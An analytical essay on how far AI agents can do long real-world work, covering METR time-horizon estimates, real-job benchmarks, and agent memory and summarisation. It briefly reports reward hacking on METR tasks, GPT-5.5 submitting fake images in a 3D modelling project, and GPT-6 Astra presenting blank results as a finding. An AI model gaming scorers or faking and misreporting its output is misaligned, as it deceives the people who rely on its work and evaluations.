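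Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the technology publication The Information. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between these two, so growth is faster than the long-run trend but not clearly faster than it was a year ago.

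A model with a 50% horizon of one working week cannot be relied on to do a week's work unsupervised. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's older data fit better if success falls equally steeply for every model. If GPT-5's steepness also applied to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 7 hours. Its 99% horizon would be 8 or 9 minutes, though such figures are doubtful. Results from actual work are lower still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that benchmark-based estimates are more than 30 times the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

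### How far to trust the figures

The human times are one weak point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for such uncertainty. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

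Leaving out people's failed attempts probably makes the horizons too short. If the people who struggle most tend to give up, the average completion time excludes them, and the task looks shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The growth rate is more certain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers all the models' results together. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

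Agents also sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scorer, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores. In January, it also revised or removed some tasks that were too easy to exploit. Any cheating that the reviewers miss would make the estimated horizon too long, especially if it occurred on the longest tasks, where there are few results.

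A company that delegates work to an agent may have no such reviewers. If it relies only on automatic tests, it will count these false successes as real.

Training can also raise scores on METR's tasks more than on other work. *How to game the METR plot*, which discusses the original suite, points out that AI companies concentrate on skills that METR tests, such as machine learning and cybersecurity. It also notes that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's measured horizon considerably. The larger suites make a few successes matter less, but they still test skills that companies concentrate on.

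Finally, METR says its task lengths are probably longer than the time an expert would need in their own job, because the people it times are new to the project. If the ratio of 81 minutes to 5 from the first section held for longer tasks, a 40-hour task would take the maintainer about two and a half hours. However, that ratio comes from a single small fault, which can't establish that it holds for longer tasks.

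The same adjustment makes the dental practice's furniture project look harder for AI. An account manager who already knows the firm's suppliers and how its orders work would take about sixty hours. A newcomer would need longer, so the project is longer than sixty hours on METR's scale. That is probably beyond the 50% horizon of the best models, even if they were as good at managing clients as they are at writing software.

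## Why real jobs are harder than tests of the same length

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of 240 real freelance projects, has a median task length of 11.5 hours, so if length were all that mattered, Opus 4.6 should have completed roughly half of them. It completed 4.17%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Part of the gap comes from skills that METR doesn't test, such as animation and 3D modelling. But models also do worse on real work in fields where they are strong, including AI research.

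### Practice that a program can score

Much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program can score code by running its tests, and a maths solution by comparing the final number with the known answer. A developer can therefore run thousands of attempts at once without anyone reviewing them.

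The dental practice's furniture project is unsuitable as practice material. An account manager who did only six-week projects would get just eight or nine results a year. The dentists' opinion of the finished waiting room would also be an unreliable score. They might like it mainly because they are relieved that the building work is over, and nobody can check by furnishing the same room again with a different sofa. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as another case where success is too poorly defined or takes too long to confirm for reinforcement learning to work easily.

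In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress. It found that three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when developers also began to use reinforcement learning more heavily. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures are an index of maths tests, METR's time horizon, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

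The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although a program can score it just as easily. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data, so it could have missed a speed-up. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on working under such limits. If that explanation is right, models can practise a task that a program can score, but they improve quickly only if developers choose to train them on it.

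AI can also improve quickly at long, complicated tasks if the result is clear. The strategy game Slay the Spire requires a long series of decisions that affect one another, but every run ends in an unmistakable win or loss. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting, the best model still wins only 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game is nearly a decade old, so models have learned a lot about it, but they also did reasonably well on a sequel released in 2026.

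### Standards nobody wrote down

Test builders have to define success in advance so that a program can score the result. Tasks whose success is hard to define tend to be left out. Naam describes this as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks, even within computer science. As a result, a model can look better on tests than at work even if its training gave it no special advantage on the tests.

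Clients often can't list what they expect of a professional. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work with 50 realistic cases, includes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the property for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would work. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale were long delayed.

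A scorer that checked only the answer to Anna's question would have passed this reply. A good accountant would have mentioned the deadline anyway, because house sales often fall through. Anna could not have asked about it because she didn't know it existed. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but anyone can confirm this one by reading the tax rule.

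### Work that people grade by hand

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes an experiment in early 2026 in which staff researcher Anson Ho gave agents some of his own tasks. The agents failed all of them, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) presented a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It got one attempt per task and no human help. Epoch graded the output by hand against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee.

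Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest on the rubric, at 65% each. The share of the work that is ready to automate may be smaller, because the rubric items that models satisfy may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, the limit on how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The agent needed to question why a fifth of its results were blank, and knowing more about Epoch would not have prevented the mistake. Nothing in the task forced it to check, whereas a similar mistake in a program would often have made a test fail.

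In a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with those tasks.

Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch has partly automated this step in its daily work.

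*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in November met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having a model review its own work would not have solved the problem.

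The gap between the two leading models is uncertain. If the November set was about as large as October's, completely failing two more tasks would put one model 17 points behind the other. The finding that six models failed to meet the standard even once doesn't depend on such small differences.

Kinniment and colleagues added judgement tasks to METR's suite in November. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score it. The researchers considered none of the AI designs useful, Newsroom America reports. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

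The evaluation designs are getting better, though. METR rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" on this task, and rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can clear the bar and still not be one that METR would use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Human graders, unlike an automatic scorer, may come to expect more as the work improves.

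### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI developed it with projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork. The projects, together worth more than $144,000, include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Human reviewers compare each agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

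| Agent or model | Date of result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Cowork | First half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. The agents had better support as well as better models. In July, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending faulty work back. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. US export controls interrupted its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22.

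The time a project takes a person was a poor guide to whether AI could do it, unlike in programming. A model that can finish a website that takes a person thirty hours may be unable to make an animation that takes three.

The July testers also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI. 新智元 reports that the AI reviewers put the models in roughly the right order, but overestimated GPT-5.5's success almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, and a reviewer could discover this only by inspecting the shapes in the 3D file. If a developer used such a reviewer to score a model's practice attempts in training, the model could learn to earn good marks with fake images.

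A second agent can still be useful as a critic, because it improves the work whenever it finds a fault, even if it misses others. But a reviewer who decides whether the work goes to the client has to find every fault that would make the client reject it.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tested agents on more than 1,500 professional tasks across more than 50 industries. Popular models scored below 25% in July 2026, according to The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) gives a similar figure, about one task in four.

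Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, the Berkeley test. Better models probably account for only part of the difference from the July results, because the same table gives 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, which already existed in July. Changes in the scoring or in the agents' tools may explain much of the rest, so the two sets of results don't form a trend. Even in September, GPT-6 Astra missed about 40% of the marks.

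### Success in actual use

AI companies can also measure how often agents succeed at the tasks their own employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates by task length.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
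|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A possible reason is that serving code has to fit into a large existing system, and an agent may lack the context that the system's regular programmers have. How easily the work can be checked doesn't obviously explain the gap, because programmers can test serving code too.

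OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that handles clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks when nobody steps in. The definition assumes that a person has already made the goal clear and remains available, which removes much of what makes real jobs hard.

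OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful at these success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers there spend as much as $23,000 a day on them.

The OpenAI figures can be roughly compared with METR's. If the logistic curve from the previous section is fitted to each month's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR first measured for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data.

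Naam reaches a similar result. He uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what METR would measure, and compares this with the companies' data on their own work. For the best model on 1 September, he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one in Google's, published with Gemini 4 Argon, which implies that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. When Naam matches the estimates to the models the companies used, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

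The ratios may exaggerate the gap because METR gives each model a fixed set of tasks, while employees choose what to delegate. The September OpenAI report describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks. The rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement if researchers delegated tidy three-hour tasks in March and messier ones in October, but overstate it if they instead learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

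Success also means something different in real jobs than in tests. If a researcher interrupts an agent after ten minutes to suggest a better dataset, that counts as an intervention, even if the agent would have produced something acceptable alone. In METR's tests, nobody interrupts the agent, and it only has to meet the scoring criteria.

Some of Naam's critics point out that real assignments can be impossible. An employee may ask for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver, or for the cause of a fault that has left no trace. If a fifth of assignments were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, however short the tasks were. The 80% horizon is therefore a fragile measure of real work, more so than the 50% horizon.

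The estimates of human time may also differ, because METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may reflect researchers who already know the code. In METR's single comparison, an outsider took 16 times as long as a maintainer. If OpenAI's estimates were shorter than METR's by the same factor, Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 2.

These objections make the size of the gap very uncertain, but probably don't remove it. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Epoch's tests also suggest a gap, and they don't rely on employees' choice of tasks or on estimates of human time.

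### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They consider AI transformative, but expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast its capabilities improve.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks. He thinks the common argument that AI is improving only at verifiable tasks comes from confusing being worse at something with not improving quickly. He says verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and some of what models learn from verifiable tasks carries over. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative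 writing may be improving more slowly than average.

AI performance on open-ended tasks is rising. Besides the gains on the Remote Labor Index and METR's evaluation-design task, Epoch's best score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November. Kapoor and colleagues could still be right that the gap is growing, because it can grow while performance on both sides improves. For example, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, scores on OpenAI's internal database migration tasks rose from 42.7% to 63.9%, while scores on its internal design tasks rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%.

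The two views are also more compatible than they sound. Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours on verifiable tests and 2 hours in real work, and both double every four months. After a year they are 320 hours and 16 hours. The gap has grown from 38 hours to 304, but real work is still about 17 months behind, as it was at the start.

The delay between progress on tests and progress on real work may be growing slowly. The rough curve for OpenAI's research tasks implies that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, compared with about 3.6 months on METR's tests. The 80% horizon stayed nearly flat, which is a worse sign for anyone who needs to delegate work reliably. But if researchers were giving AI harder tasks by October, the true delay may not have grown.

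A fixed set of real tasks would give a better answer if graders kept their standards constant. The Epoch Automation Reports come closest to this, but Epoch has already dropped the chart task because AI can do it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models pass them, the average score will understate how much of its work AI can do.

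## Memory during a long task

The corporate lawyer in the NANDA report kept sensitive contracts away from AI because it didn't retain her clients' preferences. If poor memory holds AI back on long work, agents should do worse as information piles up, and better memory should help them finish. Tests of recent models support the first prediction better than the second. Models still use long inputs less well than short ones and lose details when they summarise. But two leading models do about as well on long tasks when they work from short summaries, and notes from earlier tasks have so far raised completion rates little or not at all.

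### Weights, context windows and files

While it works, a language model can draw on its weights, its context window, and any files or databases it can open. The weights are the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. They hold general knowledge, such as how much room a wheelchair needs to turn. They normally stay fixed while people use the model, so they will contain nothing about this dental practice, however long the project runs.

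Everything specific to the job has to reach the model through its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English word averages about 1.33 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists a window of 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and one of 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first is too small for *Great Expectations*, while the second is more than large enough for *War and Peace*.

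Files can hold far more, but a model sees a file only after a tool copies some of its text into the window.

### An agent's memory over six weeks

Suppose an agent runs the dental project. At each step it reads its window, chooses an action such as opening a supplier's price list, and adds the result to the window. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents on workplace tasks whose histories grew by about 2,100 tokens a step. At that rate, a 200,000-token window fills after about 95 steps and a 1.05-million-token window after about 500. Most of that text would be material like catalogues and price lists, and a small share would be the dentists' own emails.

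Before the window is full, the software that runs the agent usually has a model summarise the history, then clears the window and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) names Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that do it. Some older systems instead dropped the oldest messages or earlier tool output. *Slipstream* (2026) points out that dropping material is risky on long tasks, because a detail that seems incidental may matter later. For example, the practice manager might mention in week one that the lift is out of service on Thursdays, which only becomes relevant in week five, when a supplier offers to deliver the reception desk on a Thursday.

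The agent can lose track of the project in several ways. While the email about the budget cut is still in its context window, the agent may overlook it among a hundred pages of prices. A summary may leave out the lift, or change "the dentists quite like the grey sofa" to "the dentists chose the grey sofa". If the agent keeps a notes file, it may write down the wrong width for the reception desk and rely on that figure for the rest of the project. When it searches its notes in week four for the budget, it may find the figure from week one.

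### The same question in a longer text

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested whether longer input does harm by itself by adding irrelevant text to otherwise unchanged questions. Five models were tested on maths, question answering and code, and they also had to recite the relevant evidence to check that they could still find it. In one case, a model could still recite the evidence, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with a short input. Accuracy fell even when the added text was blank space, so distraction can't be the whole explanation. It helped to have the model copy out the evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt containing only the copy and the question.

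Those models are now old, as are the 18 in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which became less reliable with longer inputs even on simple tasks. But some 2026 models have the same weakness. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, all became less accurate as inputs grew. When the researchers hid a fact in book text, all three did worst if it was near the middle. These inputs were at most 16,000 tokens long, 8% of a 200,000-token window.

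Models differ widely on longer inputs. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a blog post from March 2026, compares scores on a demanding retrieval test with eight hidden items. With a million tokens of input, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of between 512,000 and a million tokens. All three developers advertised a context window of a million tokens, so the size of a window is a poor guide to how well a model uses it.

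The effect of length also depends on the question. According to *Recursive Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 did well when it had to find one fact in a growing text. It began to fail at shorter lengths when the answer depended on nearly every entry, and at shorter lengths still when the answer depended on nearly every pair of entries. In the dental project, looking up when the desks arrive is easy, but checking that no two deliveries clash is hard because 20 deliveries make 190 pairs and 40 make 780.

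Extra text may lower a model's accuracy partly by shortening its reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer additions halved it. Accuracy dropped mainly on medium and hard problems.

An agent can avoid much of this by reading less. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol search them and open only parts of them. On seven benchmarks, they compared this selective reading with giving the same models the whole input at once. Selective reading changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by between -0.4 and +40.0 percentage points. It improved the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, in every comparison, by between 1.0 and 30.9 points. Some of the inputs were too long for the models' context windows, which probably explains some of the largest gains.

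### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users rarely say everything they want in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models perform when instructions arrive over several messages. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, solving school maths problems and summarising documents, and split each one into pieces. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of when the boy will be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the hourly rate, the target and the melting rate.

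A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, both with the full instruction at the start and with the pieces spread over a conversation. Performance was 39% lower on average in the conversations, even though models could try again after a wrong answer as long as there were pieces left to reveal. When the models received all the pieces together as a list, they kept 95.1% of their performance with the full instruction, so rewording the instructions did little harm.

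Most of the drop came from inconsistency. The models could often still do the task, but users could no longer count on them to do it. A model's score in its better runs, which Laban and colleagues measured at the 90th percentile, fell by 16%. The gap between its better and worse runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

Most of these conversations were far too short to fill a context window, and every message was still in view, so the models can't have failed because information was missing. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too heavily on their own earlier answers. They also gave too little weight to what the user said in the middle of the conversation. If the dentists' first message asks only for a waiting room that feels "less like a dentist's", a model might plan a room full of low armchairs.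 When it later learns that many patients are elderly, it may adjust that plan even though it should start again.

Later experiments support this account. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that accuracy on split maths problems partly recovers when researchers delete the model's earlier replies from the conversation. This helps because some of the deleted text was the model's own guesses. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in accuracy to miscommunication between user and model rather than a lack of ability. They reduced the drop by adding a component that rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training the small model Llama-3.1-8B to hold back its answer until it had the details also raised its accuracy in split conversations, from 44.7%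 to 71.7%.

The weakness persists in newer models, though it may be shrinking. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the drop was 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks because, according to The Decoder, the retest compared conversations with the list of pieces, while the 39% came from a comparison with the original instruction. Measured against the list, the 2025 drop would have been about 36%.

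*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) reports a similar experiment on ten mostly small models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, that could search a collection of documents. Across 1.5 million simulated conversations, answers were 11.7% worse on average when the question arrived in pieces. The drop was 16.3% when the search used only the user's latest message, because a message such as "it's by the same director" is nearly useless as a search query. The search method that worked best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation.

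Repeating the user's earlier messages recovers some of the performance lost in long conversations. In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the full instructions in one message and 59.1% when they were spread across a conversation. It scored 65.3% when each message repeated all the previous ones, and 76.6% when a final message restated everything. For some of the search methods that Handa and Azad tested, repetition nearly closed the gap. An account manager who has spent ten messages explaining a project will probably get better results by starting a new conversation with all the requirements in one message.

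### What summaries lose

In compaction, a model summarizes the work so far and has to decide for itself what the rest of the task will need. Chen and colleagues tested how well 12 recent models do this. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had completed in all three of its trial runs, and stopped one of those runs a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of the 12 models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. The agents finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12, they finished 68.5%.

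The effect of stopping later depended on the kind of work.

| Point at which the model summarised | Web search | Programming | Programming with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% of the way | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% of the way | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A programming agent saves its progress in the code. An agent that resumed tasks three quarters of the way through, with no record of what it had done, still finished 71.9% of them because most of the repair was already in the files. A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so a summary can lose more as the agent finds more. In the dental project, the signed orders and the floor plan are on file, but the reason the dentists rejected the blue chairs may exist only in the conversation.

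Chen and colleagues also examined the failures. When a summary left out something critical, agents were more likely to repeat work, and some ran out of steps. When a summary presented a guess as settled, they were more likely to stop early with a wrong result. The second error seems more dangerous for the dental project. If the summary omits a request for a quote, the agent will ask again, which takes a little extra time, but if it wrongly records that the dentists have chosen the grey sofa, the agent may order it.

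*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) suggests that summaries, besides losing facts, can give an agent a distorted idea of how far it has got, although the experiments do not fully separate this distortion from the effects of missing information.

Belcak and colleagues got a much more favourable result. They had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol summarise their work whenever the conversation reached a limit of between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. On six benchmarks of long tasks, accuracy stayed between 3.7 points below and 5.6 points above what the same model achieved with its full history, and the estimated cost fell to between a half and a ninth of the full-history cost. In an extreme version, the agent updated its summary and cleared its context window after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved 82.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software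 faults, compared with 84.4% with the full history.

The tests differ in how much they let an agent recover. Chen and colleagues allowed only as many further steps as the original run had taken, so an agent that repeated lost work could easily run out. They also kept the summaries very short, allowing about 230 tokens for a programming history that averaged 2,300 a quarter of the way through. Some of the agents would probably have failed even with the full history, since three successes don't guarantee a fourth. In Belcak and colleagues' tests, an agent could spend extra steps finding a lost detail again, which is closer to how people use agents. Their results are a better guide to whether summarising stops agents from finishing, while the failures Chen and colleagues found show what to look for in a summary.

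Both results depend on the agent being able to go back to the source of its information. It can reopen a file to recover a line of code, but it can't recover a remark a dentist made on the phone. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks need the exact history, and suggest keeping a complete record that the agent can search.

Summarising can work better than keeping the full history. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) describes an agent that condenses each stage of its work. When the agent kept the raw history instead, success fell by 7.3 points on web shopping and 6.7 on travel planning, and it used about twice as many tokens. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a model trained to summarise, with at most 80,000 tokens in view during training, beat one trained with a 160,000-token window and no summaries.

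Longer context windows, the most obvious alternative, are expensive. Belcak and colleagues found that, for three open-weight models, each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token window.

### Notes, reminders and separate agents

An agent can write notes to a file and look them up later instead of relying on one summary. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tests this on agents that act in a physical or simulated world. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell each time one of these parts of the file system was removed: stored images, an index, instructions that the agent had written for itself, and a process that tidied the notes.

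An agent can have the right notes and still fail to look at them when they matter. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) adds a second agent that keeps notes and decides when to remind the first. The paper tests this on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow the rules of a shop, airline or phone company. The reminders improved results in all three areas. Showing the first agent every note at every step also helped, but scored 2.8 points lower on average than selective reminders. Reminders without any stored notes made the airline results worse than no help. In the dental project, a reminder about the lift would help the agent when it is booking a delivery but distract it when it is comparing fabrics.

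Developers can also split a long task among several agents, so that each has less to read. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) argues that this avoids the errors that come with long inputs, and so helps when the parts don't depend closely on one another. For example, one agent per supplier could easily collect furniture prices. Having separate agents choose the desks and plan the floor would work less well, because each decision affects the other and the agents would have to pass summaries back and forth.

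### Whether stored memory raises completion

These methods mostly apply to one continuous task. Users in 2025 complained more about having to explain everything again in the next session, and memory features have since spread. There is little public evidence on whether the ones in consumer chat products help people finish long tasks, but researchers have tested several memory systems that developers can add to their own agents.

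*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks with an average of seven linked parts, each in a separate session. For example, an agent might buy a camera in one session and have to choose a lens that fits it in a later one. GPT-5-mini completed 16% of tasks, averaged across the different kinds, when given the complete history of earlier sessions. It completed 12% to 14% with each of five dedicated memory systems and 17% to 20% with each of four systems that retrieve passages from the history. Each part took 90 to 133 seconds with the memory and retrieval systems, compared with 74 seconds with the complete history.

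Although the averages don't show it, searching the history clearly helped with web research. The history of a task there averaged more than 120,000 tokens, and success rose from 6% with the full history to 28% with a simple keyword search of it. No method completed a single task in planning a group trip, where each new traveller's wishes depend on earlier travellers' plans. This is the task most like the dental project. But GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so today's leading models would probably do better, and the comparison between kinds of memory is more informative than the success rates.

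A more recent study found that memory systems had almost no effect. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, analysed 8,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified by agents using three memory systems, including the commercial products Mem0 and TencentDB Agent Memory. Success rates stayed within 0.4 points of those without memory, a smaller difference than the variation between runs without memory.

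Xu and colleagues had an AI judge track what the agent later did with each stored note. Most of the notes that reached the agent were irrelevant. The agent ignored 51% to 80% of the relevant ones, depending on the system. In two of the systems, most notes repeated something the agent could already see. When the agent acted on a note, the note helped far more often than it misled, but 23.2% of the attempts in which a note helped still failed.

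SWE-bench may be an unfair test of memory, because each task is a separate bug and past fixes may be of little help with new ones. Xu and colleagues also cite VibeMemBench, a benchmark of programming tasks on which earlier experience had been found to help. Even there, 11 of 12 combinations of agent and memory system did no better than the same agent with its memory turned off. It seems that useful experience exists, but current systems often fail to find it or present it in a form that the agent uses.

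Memory therefore explains only part of the gap between tests and real work. An agent with a perfect record of the dental project would still have to judge what makes a waiting room feel less clinical. Better notes also wouldn't have stopped GPT-6 Astra from misreading the blank results in Epoch's test. The lawyer's complaint is still fair, because a tool that stored her clients' preferences would save her from retyping them, even though a completion rate wouldn't measure that saving.

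### Outdated and mistaken notes

Stored notes can also do harm, most obviously when the facts change. An agent's notes might say in week one that the furniture budget is $60,000, and in week three that it is $48,000. Many systems retrieve whichever notes are most similar to the question, and these two are equally similar to "What is the budget?" *StaleBench* (2026) finds that this kind of search ranks the old version of a fact above the new one 53% of the time, which is slightly worse than choosing at random.

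When a new fact plainly replaces an old one, the agent can simply overwrite the old one. *TEPA* (2026) compares ways of storing facts that change. A system that kept every version answered 58.3% of questions correctly, while one that kept only the latest reached 89.0%, as good as the paper's own more elaborate method. In a harder test that reversed everything the agent had learned, a version of the elaborate method with no way to cancel old notes did worse than having no memory.

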